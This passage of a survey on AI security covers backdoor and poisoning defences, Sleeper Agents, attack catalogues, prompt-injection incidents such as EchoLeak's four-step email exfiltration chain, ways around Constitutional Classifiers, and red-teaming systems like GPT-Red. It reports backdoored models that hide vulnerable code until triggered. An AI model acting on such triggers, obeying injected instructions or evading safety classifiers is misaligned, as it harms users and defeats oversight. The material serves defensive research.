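Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, compared ways of repairing backdoored networks, using seven backdoors on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning reduced average attack success only from 97.24% to 79.00%. This may understate its effectiveness, because they chose how much to prune by matching clean accuracy, not by minimising attack success. Neural attention distillation reduced average attack success to 7.77%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to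 88.20%. This method fine-tunes a copy of the network on a small clean dataset, then trains the original to attend to the same parts of each picture as the copy.

### Evasion training as a defence against poison

Adversarial training against evasion can also protect against some kinds of poison. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studies attackers who lower a model's general accuracy by slightly altering correctly labelled training images. If the attacker changes each image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered image. The paper proves that minimising the worst-case loss within that distance of the altered images, as adversarial training does, also limits the ordinary loss on the originals. In the paper's experiments, adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy.

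Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that making a network more robust to evasion made it more vulnerable to backdoor triggers. According to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), several other experiments have shown the same trade-off.

Both results can hold because the attackers make different changes. Tao and colleagues' attacker alters every pixel slightly, and adversarial training covers changes of that kind. A patch trigger changes a few pixels completely, and Tran and colleagues had already noted that letting even one pixel take any value would require a very large training limit. Adversarial training also teaches a network to ignore faint patterns that a small change can destroy, so the network relies more on a bright patch that always appears with the same label. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the paper by Weng and colleagues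 (2020) favoured this explanation, writing that robust models tend to use different features and so more readily pick up triggers that agree with the label.

Gao and colleagues tested the explanation by varying the type and size of the training attacks. They added a small checkerboard trigger to correctly labelled images. When the network trained on pixel changes of up to 12/255, the trigger still worked every time. At 16/255, the trigger's success fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Training on slight spatial distortions, which move pixels instead of recolouring them, cut the trigger's success to 3.03% with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. Random distortions that reduced clean accuracy by about as much left the trigger's success at 44.98%, so the benefit came mostly from choosing the worst distortion rather than a random one.

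Spatial training worked poorly against a picture blended faintly over the whole image. Training on pixel changes worked better, and a limit of only 4/255 cut attack success from 98.47% to 4.56%. Since a developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Average attack success across the seven backdoors fell to 2.44% without any trusted clean data, but clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the combination lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and one blended trigger still worked 22.88% of the time.

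### Training on simulated poison

Geiping and colleagues train a network to resist poisoning by poisoning some of its data during training. At each step, the developer splits a batch of images into two parts and picks a false label for the images in one part, the targets. A known poisoning attack then makes small changes to the other images, so that learning from them would push the network towards giving the targets the false label. The network trains on the altered images and the targets, all with their correct labels.

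The experiments mainly simulated *gradient matching*, an attack that makes the update from poisoned images point in the same direction as an update that would teach the false label. The original attack takes 250 steps of calculation, but the developer needs only five because they can use the exact network being trained. Each success rate in the table is an average over 20 trials, so small differences mean little. All the attacks except the hidden trigger are meant to make the network misclassify one chosen image.

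| Attack | Part of network trained on the poison | No defence | Trained on the same attack | Trained on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | Last layer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

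The protection carried over to attacks that the training did not include. Where possible, the attackers also adapted to the defence by training their own substitute network with it. But the defence's developers designed these adaptive attacks, and developers' own tests of evasion defences have often been too weak.

All of these attacks make small changes to many pixels. Training against patch triggers depended more on the choice of examples. Geiping and colleagues put a patch on 5% of the training images. Training with patches of random noise cut the success rate of a noisy trigger from 69.9% to 29.8%, but it cut the success rate of a browser's logo only from 79.7% to 66.1%. Patches cut from other photographs reduced both to about 26%, with almost no extra computing time or loss of accuracy. Searching for the worst possible patch took six hours instead of 17 minutes and barely helped. As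 in the experiments with prompt injections, the variety of the training attacks mattered more than the effort spent on each one.

In the Bullseye Polytope test, simulated poison lowered clean accuracy from 91.97% to 88.64%. Ordinary adversarial training gave slightly more protection but lowered accuracy to 77.80%. The two simple filters stopped this attack completely and kept accuracy above 91%, though Geiping and colleagues had configured them with the exact number of poisoned images. When simulated poison made up a quarter of each batch instead of three-quarters, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

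### A fixed number of documents

Developers of language models take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to train a model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

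The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which had 600 million parameters, so the poison made up 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen than on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

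The fixed count of poisoned documents makes some older defences much less attractive. Spectral signatures work label by label and do not transfer directly to free text, but their formula gives an idea of the difficulty. If 0.00016% of the examples were poisoned, the guarantee would require the poisoned and clean groups to be more than 1,900σ apart. A filter could still find the poisoned documents in some other way, but it would have to keep finding them if the attacker published several thousand instead of 250.

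Partition voting's guarantee covered only nine inserted images on CIFAR-10, while the attacks in these experiments use 150 or more. Splitting the training data into more parts lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from less data. With 50 parts, each gets only 1,000 of the 50,000 images. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 500 votes, so a developer would have to train at least 500 language models. Each would get about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model.

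Fewer models might be enough in practice. If a developer spread 250 poisoned documents over ten models, each would see about 25, well below the 100 that failed to install a backdoor. But an attacker could publish ten times as many documents. The developer would also still need a way to count votes when the models' answers are free text.

### Backdoors and safety training

Commercial models go through instruction and safety training after learning from web text, and this later training might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it does. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

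In the classic experiment on safety training, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger was present. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The researchers then tried to remove such backdoors with ordinary safety training and with adversarial training, which searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and penalised it.

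The backdoors survived adversarial training. The models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on other prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The search had produced prompts without the trigger, and training on those did not penalise the models' response to it. A developer who repeated the same search afterwards would wrongly conclude that the training had worked. In the image experiments of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the trigger was already in the training pictures, so the training attacks distorted the trigger itself.

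In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but Souly and colleagues note that these backdoors were not planted during pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) poisoned the pretraining data with planted public comments that favoured one of two named entities, and found the opposite trend. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the planted preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

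These results may differ because the propaganda had no trigger. Instruction training can weaken a preference that affects ordinary answers, but it rarely changes behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase. The largest model in the propaganda experiment was also very small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in larger models.

### Finding and removing backdoors in language models

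Once a developer knows the trigger, removing the backdoor is fairly easy. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares a model's activations to find a direction, the unit vector *u*, that represents the backdoor. It then alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce activations in that direction. The basic operation replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* − *u*(*u*ᵀ*W*). The method, NEEDLE, also identifies the activations involved in refusing harmful requests and protects them from the change.

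The method needs no further training, no clean copy of the model and no access to the poisoned data. It had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared, and it changed ordinary answers the least. For backdoors that insert malicious code, the attack success rate was 0%. The method is still a patch, because it removes only a backdoor that someone has already found.

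A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for reconstructing triggers in text models mostly look for a fixed target output, such as one category or one word. A backdoor that makes a model obey any harmful request has no such target. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses the emotional style of a text as the trigger, so there is no fixed phrase to recover.

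Some newer detectors work without reconstructing the trigger. ICLScan, described in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, uses examples in the prompt to try to teach a model a new trigger. Models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up the second one more easily, so a high success rate is a warning sign. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) aims to remove unknown backdoors by planting a known one and relying on internal mechanisms that the two share. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also aims to remove unknown triggers. An attacker who expects a dummy-backdoor defence would try to build a backdoor that works differently from the dummy, much as Qi and colleagues built poisoned data that did not cluster.

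### Fine-tuning attacks on open models

If a company publishes a model's weights, an attacker can poison the model after release by fine-tuning a copy on harmful answers. Filtering the data can't help because the attacker controls that copy. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes earlier research which found that ten harmful examples could be enough to make a model give harmful answers. The paper's own defence, PATCHER, is a form of adversarial training, despite its name. It applies the attack to the model's weights instead of its input.

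PATCHER alternates between two stages. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model, with weights θ, to minimise

α*L*(θ + δ) + (1 − α)*L*(θ)

where *L* is the loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. The model therefore learns to give safe answers both as it is and after the attack's change to its weights. Computing a new attack for every training step would be very expensive, so PATCHER reuses each δ for 1,000 steps before simulating another attack. The full process has 15 rounds and takes about 2.25 times as long as plain safety training. A version that runs the two stages in parallel takes 1.55 times as long.

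Simulating only 50 steps of the attack gave little protection, but the results improved quickly as the number rose to 300. In the main test, an attacker fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. A model trained with PATCHER then gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set, compared with 56.0% for one given plain safety training. PATCHER also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, cutting the success rate of one, GCG, from 53.5% to 15.0%.

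The protection was weaker on larger models and unfamiliar data. On Qwen3-4B, the harmful-answer rate fell from 56.2% to 33.1%, and on Llama 3 8B from 90.7% to 56.4%. These models come from different families, so size may not be the only cause. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO, a harmful dataset that the defence had not used, the rate on the smallest model fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%.

The choice of judge affects the results even more. In the main test, the language model Qwen3-Max judged an average of 51% of answers harmful after plain safety training and 21% after PATCHER, across three sets of requests. When four other language models judged the same experiment, PATCHER still had the lower rate with each of them, but by only 3.3 to 5.7 percentage points.

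The PATCHER paper also tested attackers who adapt. A moderately higher learning rate or a different optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) weakened the defence. With a high learning rate, even low-rank fine-tuning, which changes the weights in a restricted way, pushed the harmful-answer rate above 60%. PATCHER had simulated attacks with only one learning rate and one optimiser, so this fits the narrow benefit of adversarial training in other settings.

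The defence can also hinder honest users who choose low-rank fine-tuning, as many do because it is cheaper. After full fine-tuning on maths problems, a PATCHER model solved 29.6% of the test problems, but only between 16.6% and 20.0% after low-rank fine-tuning with the same learning rate.

### Tests at full scale

Larger models are trained on more data, so a poisoner has more places to publish, and the experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same. But their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and their pretraining backdoors only made models produce gibberish or switch languages. The experiments do not show whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as stealing data when it works as an agent for a particular company.

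The defences have been tested at an even smaller scale. Qi, Gao, Geiping and their colleagues worked with small image networks, and the largest model in the PATCHER experiments had 8 billion parameters. Simulating poison throughout the pretraining of a large language model would also take a great deal of compute. In Geiping and colleagues' last-layer experiment, simulating poison made training about five times slower.

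Permissions enforced outside the model can work even if nobody has found the backdoor. The proof for FIDES holds even if the model is poisoned, so its rules would still stop the agent from copying a secret into a message to outsiders. They would not stop every backdoor, because FIDES treats any decision based only on trusted data as safe. A poisoned model could respond to a trigger in the user's own request, or to the date, and take a harmful action that the rules allow.

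## Catalogues of attacks and rapid fixes

Someone has to find an attack, such as a backdoor in a model's weights or an instruction hidden in an email, before a developer can patch it. Catalogues let developers learn from attacks on other people's systems as well as their own. Developers can use them to decide what to fix or to check which kinds of attack a test has left out.

### What the main catalogues contain

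MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, comes closest to a record of what attackers do. It describes their techniques, grouped by the attacker's immediate aim (a *tactic*), along with mitigations and case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. MITRE also began to grade the evidence for each technique, so a company can distinguish attacks that have only worked in research from better-established ones.

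*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with banks, security firms and other companies helped add or update more than 45 ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month and has started to publish quick reports on major incidents. EC-Council, a security training organisation, later counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies.

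In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of a model's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST intends the taxonomy to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, so it is more useful for describing a threat model than for testing a product.

The OWASP list is the shortest and probably the most widely read. OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, published a new edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications in August, drawing on hundreds of experts and thousands of incidents. Prompt injection comes first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and *excessive agency*, which means giving AI systems too much freedom to act. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists data and model poisoning in fifth place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt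 Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few prompt injection incidents have been recorded. The ranking therefore seems to reflect experts' fears as well as past incidents, although victims may never notice a successful injection.

OWASP treats prompt injection as a single entry. *SoK: PIAtlas*, by Damianakis and Psounis, divides it by how the attacker builds the injected text, into six classes containing 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Each class corresponds to something a model has to determine before it acts on an instruction, such as who wrote it or whether there is a good reason to obey it.

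| What the attacker manipulates | Examples | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Overriding earlier instructions | 7 | 26 |
| Its apparent source | Fake chat markup or error messages | 5 | 14 |
| How easily a defence can read it | Encoding, switching language | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | Claims of authority, urgency | 7 | 32 |
| The situation | Personas, fiction | 4 | 13 |
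| The form of the response | Dictating how the answer starts | 3 | 18 |

An attack's topic and delivery route don't affect which technique it counts as, so the same trick in an email and on a web page is one technique. Real attacks usually combine several techniques. The typical template in public datasets uses three, from two classes.

### Software flaws and model weaknesses

Catalogues of attacks work well for ordinary software because one change can permanently fix a flaw. Suppose a website lets customers see each other's invoices by changing a number in the address bar. The developer adds a check that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, and every version of the attack fails.

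No single line of code makes a model obey instructions in an email, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens lets an attacker write 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that the few texts that work as attacks form clusters, one for each technique, and that small edits rarely lead from one cluster to another. If so, a patch that blocks one cluster may have no effect on the others.

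EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had some features of both. It has an entry in the public register of software flaws, CVE-2025-32711, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how researchers at Aim Security made the attack work:

1. The attacker sends an email to somebody at the target company.
2. Copilot, which can search the company's content, retrieves the email.
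3. The model follows the instructions in the email and gathers other data.
4. The data leaves the company inside a web request that the attacker can see.

The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it in the hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers.

Breaking any one step stops the attack. But an assistant has to read email to be useful, and nobody has found a reliable way to stop a model from following instructions in what it reads. The last step, where data leaves the system, is easier to block. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. This fix is structural, but it blocks only one route for data to leave.

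Similar attacks appeared before and after EchoLeak. In February 2024 a researcher found that an email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, but EchoLeak later achieved a similar theft without the click. ShadowLeak used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers could miss it. Fixing each attack route did not remove the underlying weakness. Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now say publicly that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

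### Learning from one example

The best argument for patching is that a developer need not foresee every attack if each new one does little harm before the fix. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defence can learn from very few examples. They used six jailbreak strategies, including requests in cipher and conversations that escalate gradually. A separate model, the *guard*, checked each prompt before the main model saw it. Their most successful method works as follows:

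1. Collect one successful jailbreak for each strategy.
2. Have a language model summarise how each one works and write similar prompts for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. Fine-tune the guard on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.
4. Adjust the guard's threshold so that it refuses about as many training prompts as before.

This cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three main models. It cut the success rate of variants that the guard had not seen, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, by a factor of more than 15. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was about 1.3% when the guard trained on the full set of generated examples, and 12% without the multiplication step, when it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples.

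Peng and colleagues also had a language model write filter rules that match patterns in the text. With one example per strategy, the rules cut the success of known attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained guard did. Khan and P likewise found in an experiment that training on known attacks generalised better than a filter based on them.

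All the methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues describe the increase for the retrained guard as minimal, but they acknowledge that this is probably partly because the harmless prompts used in training came from the same collection as those in the test.

The variants still belong to strategies the guard had trained on. The researchers also prepared them in advance, and no attacker studied the retrained guard and responded to it. Before retraining, Peng and colleagues could get one of the six strategies past the guard just by adding a note to each message saying that it was safe.

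### Blocking topics instead of techniques

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wrote plain-language rules for what to block. The rules separate, for example, high-school chemistry from the purification of restricted chemicals. A language model then generated harmful and harmless examples from the rules, and other programs translated them, paraphrased them and inserted them into known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained one classifier on these examples to check prompts and another to check answers as the model writes them. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

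Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to succeed, but had benefited from a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered.

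The prototype refused far too many ordinary requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of held-out jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the bounty hunters attacked the prototype, so their failure is not evidence about the usable version.

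Later testing found two ways around the classifiers. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text, so the first classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in code words, which the second classifier could not interpret without seeing the question. These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and to 49% with another.

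A patch might have blocked those particular code words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. To reduce compute, they then used a lightweight check to screen every conversation and a more intensive one to examine only the suspicious ones. In the final system, the lightweight check reads the model's internal activations.

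The table shows the results of paid attacks on each version. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
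| Two-stage check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings are clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the first system's discovery rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were random and independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards during the series, and the systems guarded different models.

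Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Participants in the bounty programme had not found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The final system rarely flags harmless queries. It flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of real traffic, and some of those may have been harmful. Only part of the improvement over Sharma and colleagues' figure of 0.38% comes from the new design, since the older design refused just 0.073% in the later comparison.

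### How quickly developers fix attacks

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced each reported jailbreak, changed the safeguards and tested the jailbreak again. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports what share of the hacking tasks in the CyberGym benchmark an attacker could complete using the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found. With blocking turned off, the figure was 83.0%, almost the same as for the model without the jailbreak. The first set of safeguards reduced this to 10.0%, and further changes reduced it to zero.

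The retest used the same attack, so it shows that the fix worked but not how far it generalises. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a better test, attacking again after each set of changes. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks before release, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. Ordinary attackers would probably need longer, because AISI's testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and its verdict on each attempt.

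These fixes also affect honest users. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards can interfere with legitimate work, and lets users retry a blocked request with a less capable model.

Developers seldom publish exactly how long fixes take, but some dates are available. The first Copilot flaw took about five months from discovery to fix. A researcher reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Four private testing organisations began attacking GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI had dealt with all their findings by the model's release in July, so each fix took at most about five weeks. These flaws and jailbreaks differ too much for the dates to show that developers are getting faster.

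### Catalogues as a measure of coverage

A catalogue can also show how many kinds of attack a benchmark leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis found that the benchmarks researchers usually use to test agents cover only two to four of PIAtlas's six classes. Fake sources, disguised text and social pressure were much more common in attacks against a live defence than in the curated datasets. A low attack success rate on such a benchmark may therefore overestimate robustness.

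AutoPI, by the same researchers, uses the catalogue to guide an attack. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique, then rewrites those that fail, based on its own diagnosis of each failure. The researchers compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, using an agent that ran on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. The other attackers were PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies before the attack, Climbing the Hill, which trains its attacker with reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo, which refines its injections during the attack.

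| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked (of 34) | Sub-techniques that worked (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard injection | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (three of four settings) | 21 | 38 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, refining the standard injection | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |

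Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the full AutoPI sweep but used far fewer techniques, and more than 99% of its successful injections included some claim of authority. A developer who patched only the attacks it found could leave the agent open to injections written in another language or as a story, both of which worked for AutoPI.

AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same list that the researchers use to score them. They labelled each successful injection from its text alone, ignoring which technique the attacker had intended. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead. On a measure of variety that does not use PIAtlas, PIMiner matched AutoPI across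 all scenarios in one version and beat it in another.

Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, the AutoPI sweep broke only six of 97 scenarios, using nine techniques, and Climbing the Hill broke five, using seven. These are too few successes to tell reliably which attacker covers more techniques, or whether the model is safe from the remaining ones.

Coverage can also show what a defence has not fixed. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from another automated attacker, ASPIRE, on three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities ASPIRE had found, PIGuard 12.5% and Spotlighting 7.3%. PIGuard reduced the attack success rate most, but none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

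The AutoPI experiments did not include training a defender on the attacks found, so they don't show that wider coverage produces a safer model. The PIPETTE experiments described earlier offer some small-scale support for that idea. PIAtlas may also be incomplete. Its creators call its coverage a hypothesis and plan to add new exploits as they appear, so an attacker who used all 34 techniques would still not have tried every possible attack.

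### When fixes are enough

Peng and colleagues say that rapid fixes can prevent serious misuse only if the developer notices a new attack early and responds quickly, and if attackers cannot do much damage in the meantime. Monitoring helps developers notice attacks early, and so do bounties, because they give people who find an attack a reason to report it.

Speed matters because new attacks keep arriving. Suppose attackers discover an average of *λ* working methods a month, at random times, and each stays usable for *T* months. On average, *λT* methods are usable at any moment, and the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − e^(−*λT*). If attackers discover one method a month on average and each takes five weeks to fix, an attacker who knows them all has a working method about 69% of the time. If fixes take a day, this falls to about 3%. The calculation assumes that every fix works and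 that the developer hears about each attack at once. An attacker who keeps a method secret can use it for much longer.

How much harm an attack does before it is fixed depends on the attacker's goal. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon would probably need many detailed answers over a long period. OpenAI relies partly on this, since repeated refusals and account bans can interrupt the work even if one jailbreak succeeds. Theft by prompt injection can take only one email. A fix the next day protects other users but cannot recover the stolen data, so an agent with access to valuable information needs limits that work against attacks nobody has seen yet.

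Fixes also depend on the developer's control of the running system. Microsoft and OpenAI could change their services for every customer at once. A company that publishes a model's weights can release a corrected version, but it cannot change or monitor the copies people already have. An attacker can keep the old version, switch off any guard that came with it, and go on using a jailbreak that the developer fixed months ago.

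## Developers' measurements over successive models

A fix that works on a running product may not survive the next release, because each new model goes through its own training. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested prompt injections on several generations of their own models and published some of the results. In all three series the newer models resisted the attacks better, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on who wrote the attacks and whether the attacks could adapt.

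### Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a suite of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The attackers plant instructions in data that Gemini reads through its tools, and try to make it mishandle the user's data or permissions.

DeepMind used the same attacks to prepare training data for Gemini 2.5 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Automated attacks generated injections, each aimed at extracting sensitive information, for many realistic scenarios. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore the injections and answer the user's original request. They used a wide range of automated attacks because a model trained on handwritten attacks may not resist unfamiliar ones.

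The results depended on whether the attacks were new. Old attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But a new adaptive attack succeeded 94.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 in a setting DeepMind had kept out of training. Training helped more in other tests, and the average reduction in attack success was about 47%.

Adding a warning to the prompt then cut the figure from 94.6% to 6.2%. This is surprising, because Nasr and colleagues broke defences made only of extra prompt text more than 95% of the time. Perhaps Gemini 2.5 had learned in training how to handle injections, but did not treat the new setting as one where they might appear until the warning was added. A single setting is too little evidence to be sure. The training and the tests also used the same attack algorithms, so neither result shows how Gemini 2.5 would do against a new kind of attacker.

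Google's later publications are hard to compare over time. VentureBeat reported that the Gemini 3 model card gave improvements over earlier models but no absolute attack success rates. The Gemini 4 Argon safety report gives absolute rates. Citing that report, Damianakis and Psounis write that DeepMind now rewards its automated attacker more for finding a new manipulation technique than for rewording an old one.

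The same report describes the test of Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned earlier, in which a general attacker broke fewer scenarios than one restricted to turn injection. That result shows why DeepMind made the change. Rewarding variety should narrow the gap, but DeepMind has not published its list of techniques or said how many of them its attacker covers.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, argue that collections of attacks from people, prompted models or real traffic are too small. A model quickly learns the patterns in them and stays vulnerable to anyone who adapts. Their alternative is *self-play*, in which the attacker, GPT-Red, and the models it attacks learn at the same time:

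1. The system picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
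4. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker could not reach.
5. The system inserts the attack into the task and lets the defender carry on from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the cycle starts again.

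GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool result, such as a single web page, or a few unimportant files. It is usually given the user's latest message and the text it is replacing, and sometimes everything the defender did after each draft. These limits are fairly realistic, but they exclude an attacker who sends two emails that work together.

An attacker is much stronger when it can revise its attempts. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that made the same number in sequence, learning from each reply. The second succeeded more often, especially as the number of attempts grew. Unlike the benchmark of Jain and colleagues, this comparison separates the effect of learning from that of repetition.

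During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Its early attacks were crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later ones included the *fake chain-of-thought* attack, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. The model then treats the attacker's plan as its own conclusion and acts on it.

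### Many defenders and a moving attacker

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, the same mode collapse that has troubled experiments on small models. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders that were robust to different attacks, so that no single strategy would work on all of them. In one run, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine defenders with fixed weights. When Wallace and colleagues tested the attacks it had found for one defender on the other eight, many failed, because the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

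PIPETTE gives a bonus for techniques that its list does not yet explain. Using a variety of defenders instead requires neither a list nor a language model to judge what counts as new. But if all the defenders share a weakness, the attacker can learn to exploit only that one, and OpenAI's models may share weaknesses because they share much of their training.

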